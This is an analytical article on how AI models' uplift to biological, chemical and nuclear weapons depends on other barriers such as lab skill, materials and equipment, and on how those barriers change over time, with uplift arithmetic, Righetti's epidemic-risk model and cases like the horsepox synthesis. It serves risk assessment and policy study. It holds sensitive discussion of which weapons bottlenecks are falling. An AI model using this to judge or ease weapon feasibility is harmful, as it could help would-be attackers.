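# Present-day weapons barriers and the misuse risk from future AI models

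## The argument from today's barriers

According to the argument from today's barriers, an AI model would be of little help to someone trying to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, because that person would also need laboratory skill, materials and equipment. Most people have none of these, the argument goes, so even very good answers from a chatbot would not get them far. Developers of large language models, government institutes and outside researchers all try to estimate how much a model could help, and some of them use this argument to support a low estimate.

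The argument often describes the present accurately. But people may use a model for years after its assessment, and skill, materials and equipment may become easier or harder to get in that time. The argument can therefore stop being true even if the model doesn't change.

### The basic terms

Suppose a man wants to build a wooden boat. He needs plans, timber, tools, a dry shed, and the skill to fit planks tightly together. An AI model gives him excellent plans, but he still has no timber or shed, and any boat he built would leak. The plans have hardly changed his chance of building a boat that floats.

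Each thing he lacks is a *barrier*. For weapons, a barrier is anything other than lack of intent that stops a person from making or using one, such as missing skill, materials, equipment or legal access. *Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of success from using an AI model, compared with a *baseline*, the situation without the model. The boat builder's baseline is what he could have done with library books, web searches and a neighbour's help.

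*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds beyond a chosen baseline. The term comes up most often in debates about open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by international experts, describes a broad consensus that assessors should compare the release of such a model with what already exists, including closed models and other technologies. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses the company's first open-weight model this way, using comparable open-weight models as the baseline.

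Planing the plank takes *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or from a teacher. Abi Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of an instruction in a laboratory protocol to "pipette gently", which means to move a small volume of liquid without damaging what is in it. How gently depends on the molecule, the volume and the instrument, and experienced workers adjust the pressure of their thumb by feel.

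Tacit knowledge includes more than bodily skill. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes "somatic" knowledge (muscle memory) from "weak" tacit knowledge, the unwritten tweaks to a procedure that someone could explain if asked, and "communal" knowledge, which emerges where several fields of expertise meet. The paper says that AI assistants may have little effect on muscle memory but could make up for a lack of the other two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) now lists some kinds of tacit knowledge among the things general-purpose AI systems can provide. An assessor therefore cannot simply assume that AI supplies information but not skill.

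### The premises

The argument has three stated premises and a conclusion:

1. Making and using a weapon takes several things at once: information, hands-on skill, materials, equipment and a place to work. A person who lacks any one of them fails.
2. An AI model supplies only some of these, chiefly information and help with planning.
3. The others are out of reach for most people.
4. Therefore the model's help makes no practical difference.

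Writers who make this argument emphasise different points. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, stresses that most of the steps after planning are physical. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) stresses that information is usually only an early stage in a longer chain. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, emphasises that a weapons programme has to combine many stages and many people's skills into a working whole. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still counts limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill among the significant barriers for non-experts, though it also notes an analysis arguing that such judgements overstate these barriers.

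That dispute is about premise 3, and much of it depends on which skills are meant. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier to novices but deny that basic bench skill is much of one. If they are right, whether premise 3 holds depends on how much expert judgement a given route to a weapon needs, and grouping both kinds of skill as "tacit knowledge" obscures this. Their estimates are based on their and their co-writers' experience, about 60 years in total, and on the large numbers of students and amateurs who learn such work.

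The words "most people" also weaken the argument, because the danger comes from the few who intend harm. Among them, an AI model matters most to those who already have everything except what the model supplies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats a 2022 estimate that about 30,000 people worldwide had the skill to follow even basic protocols for assembling a virus. Premise 3 is true of everyone else, but the conclusion does not follow for these 30,000, who do not need AI to teach them laboratory work but might gain from its help with other tasks. The argument is strongest when an assessor applies it to a specific group, such as untrained individuals working alone.

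### The unstated premise

Grant all three premises. They describe the world on one day, and so does the conclusion. Anyone who wants to conclude that a model is safe to release needs one premise more:

- The other things will stay out of reach for as long as people can use the model.

In the boat example, suppose that two years later a workshop in the next town starts cutting planks to order from customers' drawings and renting out a shed by the week. The man's plans, which were nearly useless to him when he got them, are now most of what he needs. Someone who judged the plans harmless or pointless on the first day would have been right that timber was an obstacle then, but wrong to conclude that it would keep him from ever building the boat.

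A *snapshot assessment* is a judgement of a model's risk based on the barriers in place that day. The *period of use* is the time during which people can still use the model. The unstated premise matters whenever the period of use extends beyond the day of the assessment, which it nearly always does.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report on a pair of open-weight models from a group of Swiss institutions. They imagine a moderately sophisticated attacker who tries to make a weapon at home. They exclude biological weapons from this scenario because the attacker would need specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the components are hard to obtain and assemble. They add that testing for these weapons risks is important for frontier models, the most capable of their day, but not a primary concern for a medium-sized model like theirs.

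Their case for release rests on testing as well as barriers. They removed the models' trained refusals and tested the resulting versions, which in the cases they examined gave no information beyond what is already on the web. They also gave a Swiss federal laboratory for protection against such weapons early access for its own evaluation. But they set biological weapons aside because of the equipment needed, and that reason depends on what a private person could obtain in 2026. If that changes, the weights will still be in circulation.

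### Two gaps in time

One gap is the time between the assessment and the model's last use. The barriers its users face change during that time while the model stays much the same, though *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that improvements after release can make a system much more capable than its first safety evaluations showed.

The argument is also weaker when a writer uses present barriers to dismiss the risk from future models. Premise 2 is then in doubt along with the unstated one, because a later model may supply more than information and planning. It might coach a novice through a procedure in real time, or write the instructions for machines that do the handling. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* describes a camp which holds that AI will add nothing to what the best human designers can do, and that malicious actors, even states, would need too much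 top expertise for production to be feasible. That claim has no time limit, so it covers every future model. The commentary itself takes a more guarded position. It argues that AI tools will not let anyone manufacture viruses without access to the supply chain of biology, and draws a conclusion about near-term risk. Peppin and colleagues likewise limited their conclusion to the models of their time. Careful authors tend to state the period their conclusions cover, and readers go wrong when they ignore that limit.

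For a model already in use, the length of the gap depends on who controls the weights. People can reach a *hosted model* only through a service run by its developer or another provider. If a barrier falls in 2028, the provider can tighten the filters, restrict accounts, switch to a retrained version or shut the service down. A snapshot assessment of such a model therefore has to hold only until the next review, provided someone does the review and acts on it.

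An open-weight model cannot be corrected this way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that nobody can roll back every copy or ensure that every copy gets a safety update. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), users can also modify, host and share the model out of the developer's sight. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that if an assessor later moves a released model into the "red zone" of unacceptable risk, mitigation must shift to measures in the wider world, because the release cannot be undone. Anyone who clears an open-weight model because of today's barriers is therefore predicting, at least implicitly, that those barriers will hold for as long as the model is used, a period with no known end.

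As better models spread, an old open-weight model loses users and adds less to the danger, which may limit the harm from any one release. But the same framework warns that small increases in risk over successive releases can compound into a large one, which assessments would miss if they compared each new model only with the last. Open-weight models are also not necessarily far behind closed ones. The *Threat Actor* paper reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before release in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology.

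### An objection from 2024

The doubt about time appears in earlier work. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan, et al., 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions that measure how much a language model knows in areas close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. An appendix covers the argument from barriers as a common objection to such a test, namely that the true bottleneck may be equipment and reagents (the supplies an experiment uses up) and that knowledge may hardly matter.

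Their main reply challenges the unstated premise. They write that it is unclear how far the existing bottlenecks in reagents and equipment will remain, given accelerating progress in laboratory automation, the outsourcing of laboratory work, and the spread of "citizen science" laboratories open to amateurs. They add that some knowledge helps a person get around a shortage of equipment and reagents. This bears on premise 2, because the knowledge AI supplies can then help make up for the materials it does not supply. Finally, they argue that knowledge raises the expected harm even while the other barriers stand, because someone who gets past those barriers can do more damage with knowledge of a more dangerous agent.

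This short passage defends the paper's own benchmark and contains no measurements. The word "unclear" does not establish that the barriers will fall. They might rise, since the same paper favours screening all orders for synthetic DNA, which would raise one of them. But the passage does shift the burden of proof to any assessor who relies on a bottleneck, who has to give some reason to expect it to last. Li and colleagues are equally cautious about their own test, and say that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning needed to combine its knowledge into the steps of a real project.

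Later writers have named similar trends. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points to falling prices for made-to-order DNA, though its figure of a halving every 15 months comes from a 2009 source. It also points to *cloud laboratories*, where machines run experiments for paying customers who send instructions remotely. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said that partial automation and the growing number of AI tools for biology might spread skills that had served as barriers. In October 2026 the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported experts' views in *AI让生物武器更易研发 专家：知识门槛正在降低* ("AI makes biological weapons easier to develop; experts: the knowledge threshold is falling"). The experts said that AI cannot yet let an ordinary person make a biological weapon easily, because the work takes skill, as well as equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars.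 They also feared that the practical threshold would keep falling as laboratories automate.

### Why most of the evidence concerns biology

Nearly all the trials and forecasts on this question are about biological weapons, partly because the possible harm is so large. An agent that passes from person to person multiplies after release, so a small group could in principle do damage far out of proportion to the amount it made. For this reason, Li and colleagues built their biological questions mainly around transmissible agents.

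Brendan Walker-Munro, an Australian security researcher cited by Lianhe Zaobao, says that laboratories have been able to produce dangerous biological material for decades and that the real limit has been expertise. A language model might supply that expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the materials and technology of biological weapons overlap considerably with those of legitimate research, so cheaper and more automated tools for medicine could also lower barriers to misuse.

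Applying results from biology to other weapons requires further argument. Xu and colleagues list components, assembly and packaging for delivery as the hard parts of a nuclear weapon, and a robot that handles cell cultures helps with none of them. Chemical weapons fall between the biological and nuclear cases. Their makers need controlled starting materials and have to synthesise, purify and deliver the product, but a chemical does not multiply, so the quantity a person can make limits the harm. Xu and colleagues' scenario of an attacker at home includes chemical weapons but excludes biological and nuclear ones. Cyberattacks need no reagents or laboratory, so the argument from physical barriers barely applies to them.

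## How the other barriers set the size of AI uplift

An AI model's uplift depends on the barriers it lowers and also on the ones it leaves standing. To put numbers on this, assessors often treat an attempt as a chain. The person has some chance of getting past each barrier, and the chance of success is the product:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of passing one barrier for someone who has already passed the ones before it. If any p is small, the product is small.

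### Seven steps at 50%

Olvera uses the chain to argue that AI cannot add much, because it helps substantially with only the first of the difficult steps. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. She concludes that an unskilled person without very substantial resources will find the full chain nearly impossible, even with better odds on some steps, because so many others remain difficult.

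Given her numbers, she is right about the total. If a model made one of the seven steps certain, a novice's chance of success would rise from 0.8% to 1.6%. Making three steps certain would raise it to about 6%, so the typical novice would still fail.

But a rise from 0.8% to 1.6% is also a doubling. Whether that matters depends on how many people try and how much harm one success does, and the calculation includes neither.

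The 50% figure is an illustration, not a measurement, and the answer depends on it more than on the number of steps. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research institute GovAI, Righetti (2025) made a similar calculation as a rough check. He took a laboratory procedure with 14 hard steps and applied a 3% error rate per step from a study of surgery, which gives a 65% chance of completing the procedure. Righetti acknowledges that surgical errors are weak evidence about laboratories, but the comparison shows that a procedure with twice as many steps as Olvera's can still be likely to succeed.

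The calculation also assumes one try per step. With three independent tries, a step with a 50% chance of success has an 87.5% chance, and the chance of completing all seven steps is 39%. Olvera has good reasons for thinking that retries are difficult, and they support a low estimate better than the multiplication does. Biological materials perish, each check on them brings its own risks, and someone working in secret cannot call a service technician when a machine drifts out of calibration.

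Researchers also disagree about how many steps AI improves. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* gives examples of laboratory guidance from current models and concludes that these models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. If a model raised the chance of success at three of Olvera's seven steps from 0.5 to 0.8, the overall chance would rise fourfold, from 0.8% to 3.2%. But a novice with good guidance may still fail at the bench, so an assessor cannot work out the new chances from such examples.

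All these figures describe one moment, and Olvera is fairly careful about that throughout the series. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* and listed nine factors that make such weapons rare. Its introduction claims only that near-term developments in AI may change less than people think, and the introduction to *Tacit Knowledge* limits its reassurance to "the near to mid-term".

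### A worked example

Here is an invented example with three barriers. The numbers make the arithmetic easy and do not estimate anything real. Without AI, a person has a 0.2 chance of getting the knowledge right, a 0.01 chance of managing the laboratory work and a 0.5 chance of acquiring the materials and equipment:

0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.001

An AI model raises the chance for knowledge to 0.8 and helps with nothing else:

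0.8 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.004

Relative uplift is fourfold and absolute uplift is 0.003. An assessor might well call three in a thousand negligible.

Some years later, the laboratory work has become easier, and the person's chance of managing it is 0.1. The AI model is the same. The person's chance of success is now 0.01 without the model and 0.04 with it. Relative uplift is still fourfold, but absolute uplift is 0.03, ten times what it was.

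The number of extra attacks depends on absolute uplift, which in this model is

absolute uplift = (k₁ − k₀) × R

where k₀ and k₁ are the chances of getting the knowledge right without and with the model, and R is the product of all the other chances. An assessor who reports "0.003" has built the day's value of R into the result. One who reports "fourfold" has left R out, so the figure survives a change in the laboratory barrier, but nobody can turn it into a risk without estimating R separately.

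Now suppose that one person makes an attempt each year for five years. If the barriers stay flat, the model adds 5 × 0.003 = 0.015 expected successes. If the laboratory chance starts at 0.01 and doubles every year, the total is much larger:

| Year | Laboratory chance | Success without AI | Success with AI | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
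| 3 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.048 |
| Total | | 0.031 | 0.124 | 0.093 |

This total is about six times the total for a flat barrier. More than half of it comes in the fifth year and only about 3% in the first, which is the year a snapshot assessment describes. An assessor who does not know which path the barrier will follow can weight each total by the likelihood of its path. Dividing the larger total between the AI model and the easier laboratory work is a separate problem.

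### Complements and substitutes

Two things are *complements* if having one makes the other more useful, as with a boat's plans and its timber. They are *substitutes* if one can replace the other. In the example, easier laboratory work is a complement to the AI model, as is anything else that eases a barrier the model does not affect. Easing such a barrier increases the model's absolute uplift in proportion.

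A substitute for the AI model, by contrast, reduces its uplift. Suppose a new tool, such as a better search service or a rival model, gives everyone most of the information the AI model would provide. The chance of getting the knowledge right without the model rises from 0.2 to 0.7, while the chance with it stays at 0.8. If the chance of success in the laboratory is still 0.01, absolute uplift falls from 0.003 to 0.0005.

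The model adds little only because success without it has risen from 0.001 to 0.0035, so the danger has not fallen along with the uplift. A low uplift figure can therefore mean either that hardly anyone could succeed even with the model or that many people could succeed without it.

One invention can both complement an AI model and substitute for it. For example, a laboratory service that carries out the work and also corrects its customers' faulty instructions might raise the chance that the laboratory work succeeds to 0.1 and the chance of getting the knowledge right without the model to 0.7. Absolute uplift would then be 0.005, compared with 0.003 before the service existed and 0.03 if the service did only the handling. So an assessor who sees laboratory work becoming ten times easier cannot just multiply the uplift by ten, and has to ask what else the new service supplies.

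Barriers can also rise. If stricter checks on buyers cut the chance of acquisition from 0.5 to 0.1, every uplift figure in the table would fall by four-fifths. Righetti says his own estimates would also change if better screening of DNA orders became mandatory.

### Where simple multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the chances of passing each barrier gives the right answer only if each chance is for people who passed the earlier barriers. Someone who succeeds at difficult laboratory work is probably capable and persistent, and so has a better chance than the average novice of obtaining supplies and escaping notice. An assessor who multiplies averages for the whole population therefore underestimates the overall chance of success.

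Righetti warned his reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who split an event into many stages tend to arrive at a low overall probability, because they forget to assume at each stage that the earlier ones succeeded, or they hesitate to give any single stage an extreme probability. One reviewer still had trouble, replying that laboratory and practical success were too intertwined to separate.

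Correlation between barriers also weakens the effect of lowering one of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person in a hundred can do the laboratory work and has a 0.9 chance of managing everything else. A new tool lets nine more in every hundred do the work, but they are less capable and have a 0.4 chance of managing the rest. The share who succeed rises fivefold, from 0.009 to 0.045, although the share who can do the laboratory work rises tenfold.

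If a barrier is impassable, the chance of passing it is zero, so the product is zero and AI help with the other barriers makes no difference. The argument from today's barriers is strongest in this case, but it is fragile, because any chance above zero allows some uplift. In the three-barrier example, raising the laboratory chance from 0 to 0.05 raises the uplift from 0 to 0.015. An assessor also has to show that no other route avoids the barrier. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that biology has such a barrier today. They said that no single technical step would block all attempts, and compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it.

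The chain also treats a barrier as something a person either passes or doesn't, but people get further if they spend more time and money. The online essay *a call for a quantitative report card for ai bioterrorism* therefore recommends measuring capability by the time and money a task takes. It is a reply to sceptics who point out that a terrorist could eventually do with an academic search engine whatever he does with a language model. He could, but it may take longer than he is willing to work.

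Righetti estimated how long would-be attackers would persist, using past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters. Of those who put in a month of effort, he estimated that 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The median survey respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success at the laboratory work after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining these estimates, Righetti finds that 63% of the expected successes come from people who work for at least a year, although few would persist that long. An AI model could therefore add to the risk just by saving time, because people who now give up could then succeed. But to raise the overall success rate by much, it would have to enable novices to succeed within three to six months, which Righetti considers a comparatively high bar.

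### When the model itself improves

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI model stays the same while its surroundings change. But a released model can also become more useful as people adapt it or connect it to other software. For example, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports an expectation that people will soon send their biology questions to AI agents, which will use a range of specialised biological tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

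In the chain model, the effect of an improvement depends heavily on which barrier it affects. In the worked example, the AI model already raises the knowledge chance to 0.8, so perfect knowledge would raise the chance of success only from 0.004 to 0.005. But suppose that, a year after release, new software lets the same model coach people at the bench, and their laboratory chance rises from 0.01 to 0.03. The chance of success with the model becomes 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.012, and absolute uplift is 0.011, nearly four times the original figure.

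Righetti describes several forms such coaching might take, including live advice from a camera feed and practice exercises that adapt to the learner. He presents them as things near-future systems might do, and they may need new models rather than additions to old ones. Still, an assessor who tested only a model's answers to written questions would measure its effect on knowledge but miss a later effect on laboratory work.

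Model improvements can combine with falling barriers. If the laboratory chance without AI had already risen to 0.1, and coaching also tripled that chance, the chance of success with the model would be 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, against 0.01 without it. Absolute uplift would be 0.11, more than 36 times what the assessor found on the first day.

### Righetti's six-part model

Righetti has built the most detailed public version of the chain. He considers only one kind of attack, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He multiplies six quantities:

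- the number of people with a given education and enough money to try
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining supplies and avoiding the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

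The first five quantities give the yearly chance of such an epidemic, and the sixth converts that chance into expected deaths. AI might affect several of these quantities at once.

In his main hypothetical scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus in a laboratory within three months rises by 10 percentage points with AI in a randomised trial. The scenario also assumes that AI helps such graduates write attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory. He estimates the risk before any new safeguards. His rounded central values are below, with arrows showing where the scenario changes them.

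| Group | People | Laboratory success | Practical success | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 65% | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti's summary tables mislabel the practical success column as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". His detailed table and results show that the figures are success rates. The figures also vary within his report. For graduates, the rate is 26% in the detailed table, 33% in the executive summary and 50% in the text.

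Practical success stays the same in the scenario because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower ability of the additional people who get through the laboratory stage.

The number of people able to carry out such work rises from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). It rises less than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable are graduates and others, who are less likely per head to try than biology PhDs. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (about 1,000 to 305,000). The intervals for the chance of an epidemic overlap, but this does not mean that the scenario might leave the risk unchanged, because much of the uncertainty, such as how many people would ever want to do this, is common to both cases.

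Multiplying the table's rounded values gives slightly different results from his simulation. With a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, the results are about 0.16% and 1.1% a year, close to his simulated medians. The gap is wider for deaths. His central toll for an epidemic is 2.5 million, and 0.15% of that is 3,750, but his simulation gives 2,000. This is probably because 2.5 million is the average of a very lopsided distribution, raised by a few enormous epidemics, while 2,000 is a median.

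Nearly half of the estimated increase in risk comes from an assumption about motives, for which there is very little evidence. Righetti doubles the rate of attempts among graduates and others, reasoning that more people will try once they know that AI makes success more likely. Without that doubling, the rounded values give a risk of about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%. One reviewer considered raising the rate but decided that doing so was too speculative, and two others made similar comments.

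Righetti notes that removing one layer of defence has less effect when the other layers are strong, and that removing more than one can multiply the effect. He shows this by changing two of his inputs, first separately and then together. If only the graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year because other bottlenecks limit the effect. If only their rate of attempts rises, to one per million a year, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

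Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, reviewed an earlier draft in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates. Their combined median estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic were 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) without the AI advance and 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) with it. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The specialists alone expected the number of capable people to reach 350,000, about a third of Righetti's figure.

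The reviewers had read his reasoning before they answered, which he acknowledges may have anchored them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A larger survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, who had not seen his estimates, is a better check. On its most comparable question, which also covered laboratory accidents, respondents expected the risk to rise from 0.3% to about 2% a year. Both groups and Righetti expect roughly a sixfold or sevenfold increase, and differ more about the starting level.

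One of the reviewers who expected a smaller rise wrote that the cost of resources and access to them "puts some ceiling on the upper limit of increase", and that the risk would rise substantially if those resources also became cheaper and easier to get. Righetti's scenario varies what AI can do but keeps the cost of equipment the same, although he writes that new automating tools separate from AI might change how hard the laboratory tasks are. Each quantity in his model is explicit, so an assessor can change one and repeat the calculation for a later year.

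### When a snapshot is enough

If a model's uplift is small on the day of the assessment, it stays small throughout the period of use under these conditions:

1. The barriers that the model does not affect, taken together, stay about as high as they are now, or rise, for as long as people can use the model.
2. The model does not begin to help with a barrier that it left alone when the assessor tested it.
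3. The number of people who try does not grow much.
4. The estimated chances are right for the people the assessor is worried about, including the way success at one step predicts success at the next.

The first condition is much easier to meet for a hosted model than for an open-weight one, because it has to hold for the whole period of use.

An assessor can sometimes drop the first condition by estimating the furthest the barriers might fall. If the laboratory chance in the worked example could not plausibly rise above 0.02 within five years, the total uplift could not exceed 5 × 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.03. An assessor who finds 0.03 tolerable can approve the model without predicting exactly how the barrier will change. The conclusion can also hold when a barrier falls if a substitute for the model becomes available at the same time, but it then shows only that this model adds little to a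 growing danger.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts find AI uplift in biology hard to quantify because data are uncertain, environments vary and tacit knowledge plays a role. They say this makes it harder to set credible baselines and track change over time. A real assessor would not know whether the laboratory chance was 0.01 or 0.03, and it could double before anyone had measured it well enough to notice.

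## How past judgements of weapons barriers held up

Officials and scholars have recorded at various dates what they thought people could or could not do to make a biological weapon. Some of these judgements are now old enough to compare with later events, although nobody has measured year by year how hard it is to make one.

Comparisons between past judgements and later events are easy to get wrong. If a committee writes that nobody can do something today and a laboratory does it next year, the committee may still have been right. An experiment on a harmless virus may be weak evidence about a dangerous one. So it matters exactly what the committee judged, on what evidence, and for how long it meant the judgement to hold.

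### Smallpox and the horsepox virus

Since smallpox was eradicated in 1980, anyone wanting to use it as a weapon would first have had to obtain the virus. The only known stocks are in one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia. In 2014 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, had changed the situation.

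A scientific working group met in April 2015 and an advisory group in June. WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) records their conclusion that re-creating the virus from synthetic DNA was already possible and always would be. The working group thought a skilled technician could do it, or students with experience of viruses. It cited the growing supply and falling price of synthetic DNA, the spread of know-how, and earlier work on related viruses. Nobody had reported carrying out the whole experiment.

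By the summer of 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta had made horsepox virus, a relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA bought from a company. According to *Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (Berger, 2024), the researchers told a WHO committee that the work had taken six months and cost $100,000.

The project's success surprised some people. Live Science's *People Could Make Smallpox from Scratch in a Lab, Scientists Warn* quotes one person who recalled that many had said it could not be done. Seth Lederman, whose company sponsored the project, said in an interview published by Michigan Public (2018) that success had seemed very unlikely, and that his team may have spent less time on the implications for that reason.

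The WHO's advisers, however, had judged a year earlier that the barrier was gone, and the horsepox work supports their judgement. Paul Duprex of Boston University said in CIDRAP's *Canadian group creates poxvirus, prompting dual-use discussion* that the result "shouldn't surprise anyone", and *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* describes it as demonstrating capabilities that scientists already assumed existed.

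Evans had been a member of the WHO's working group, so he was testing a judgement he had helped make. He was also an expert with a university laboratory, so his success is not evidence that a technician or a student could do the same. That part of the WHO's judgement, which matters most for misuse, remains untested.

The experiment may also have lowered the barrier it tested. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) argued that the published paper explained how the team had overcome several obstacles, and so brought the return of smallpox a step closer. A committee that reviewed the manuscript for the journal had unanimously supported publication, on the grounds that the team had used known methods and that the paper did not specifically enable anyone to make smallpox virus. In Nautilus' *The Case for More Pox Research*, biosecurity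 analysts likewise concluded that the work did not substantially raise the risk, particularly from inexperienced people. They disagree with the Pandora Report article about how much a worked example helps someone who would otherwise have to solve the same problems alone. If that article is right, experts can lower a barrier for others by publishing how they got past it.

The WHO had meanwhile started to strengthen other defences. *Smallpox eradication* (2016), which the WHO's secretariat wrote before the horsepox result, reported that re-creating the smallpox virus would become easier and cheaper. The WHO's advisers revised the recommendations on handling and synthesising the virus's DNA and called for better preparation for an outbreak. According to a later WHO report, member states asked in May 2016 for a review of which research still needed live virus.

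### The 2018 table of bottlenecks

The horsepox paper came out in January 2018. The same year, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a broader judgement for the Department of Defense, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*. The committee ranked a dozen possible misuses of synthetic biology by how much concern they deserved, considering how usable the technology was, how usable the product would be as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how far defenders could limit the harm.

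For eleven of the twelve misuses, the committee also listed the bottlenecks that held them back and, beside each bottleneck, the developments that could relax it. Four of the entries, in simplified form, are:

| Possible misuse | Bottleneck in 2018 | Development to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Re-creating known viruses | Getting a working virus from synthetic DNA | Demonstrations that this works |
| Re-creating known bacteria | Making and joining long pieces of DNA | Better synthesis and assembly |
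| Creating new pathogens | Little knowledge of what a new organism needs in order to live | Growth in that knowledge |
| Making chemicals in microbes | Producing large quantities | Higher industrial productivity |

The committee shaded the developments that it expected commercial demand to drive. Companies would pursue these regardless of what weapons makers or biodefence agencies did.

The committee called its ranking "a snapshot in time" and wrote that nobody could predict precisely when the developments would occur. It gave no dates or probabilities, but it did name what could make each judgement out of date, which later assessors could check. The horsepox synthesis was the kind of demonstration described in the first row, and the committee placed the re-creation of known viruses among its three highest concerns.

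The table covers technical obstacles and has no entry for AI or laboratory automation. The National Academies committee dealt with skill, money and organisation in another part of its framework. In a separate chapter on fields beyond synthetic biology, the committee wrote that the difficulties that had held back earlier weapons were still important, but that advances in those fields might remove them.

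The table also lists no developments that would tighten a bottleneck. The committee considered defences elsewhere in the report, but an assessor who updated a judgement from the table alone could only raise the estimate of risk.

### AI-designed viruses

A second National Academies committee assessed biological design tools, which are AI models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. Fuller (2025) announced its findings that March in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. The committee's report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025), found that these tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, which might do harm on a local scale. They could also model some features of existing pathogens, though with serious limitations. But no available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to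 do so.

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had written complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people. The team made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked.

A bacteriophage is a virus, so on a literal reading the committee's statement was out of date within six months. It may have been wrong when the committee published it. The general models behind the work were already public in March, although the researchers later trained them further. At that time, nobody had reported getting a working virus from them, and a statement about what available tools can do depends on what people have tried with them.

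On a narrower reading, the National Academies committee was right. The researchers used a well-studied natural phage as a template, so they did not start from nothing. The committee also explained, in its chapter on design, that it had chosen its examples with epidemics and pandemics in mind. Designing a virus that spreads among people is a harder problem than designing a phage, and the phage result does not show that AI can solve it.

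The committee had also written that AI design tools do not necessarily make physical production easier, though automated laboratories might do so later. The phage work fits that judgement, since the researchers had to make and test each design, and about 95% of the designs failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, which covers events as late as September 2026, still describes physical synthesis and testing as necessary to learn whether an AI-generated design is useful.

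The 2018 committee put the creation of new pathogens low on its list, partly because scientists knew so little about what makes a new genome viable. But it warned in a note to its table that some methods might overcome a bottleneck with less explicit knowledge. The AI models did something similar for phages, producing genomes that worked although nobody had a full theory of why.

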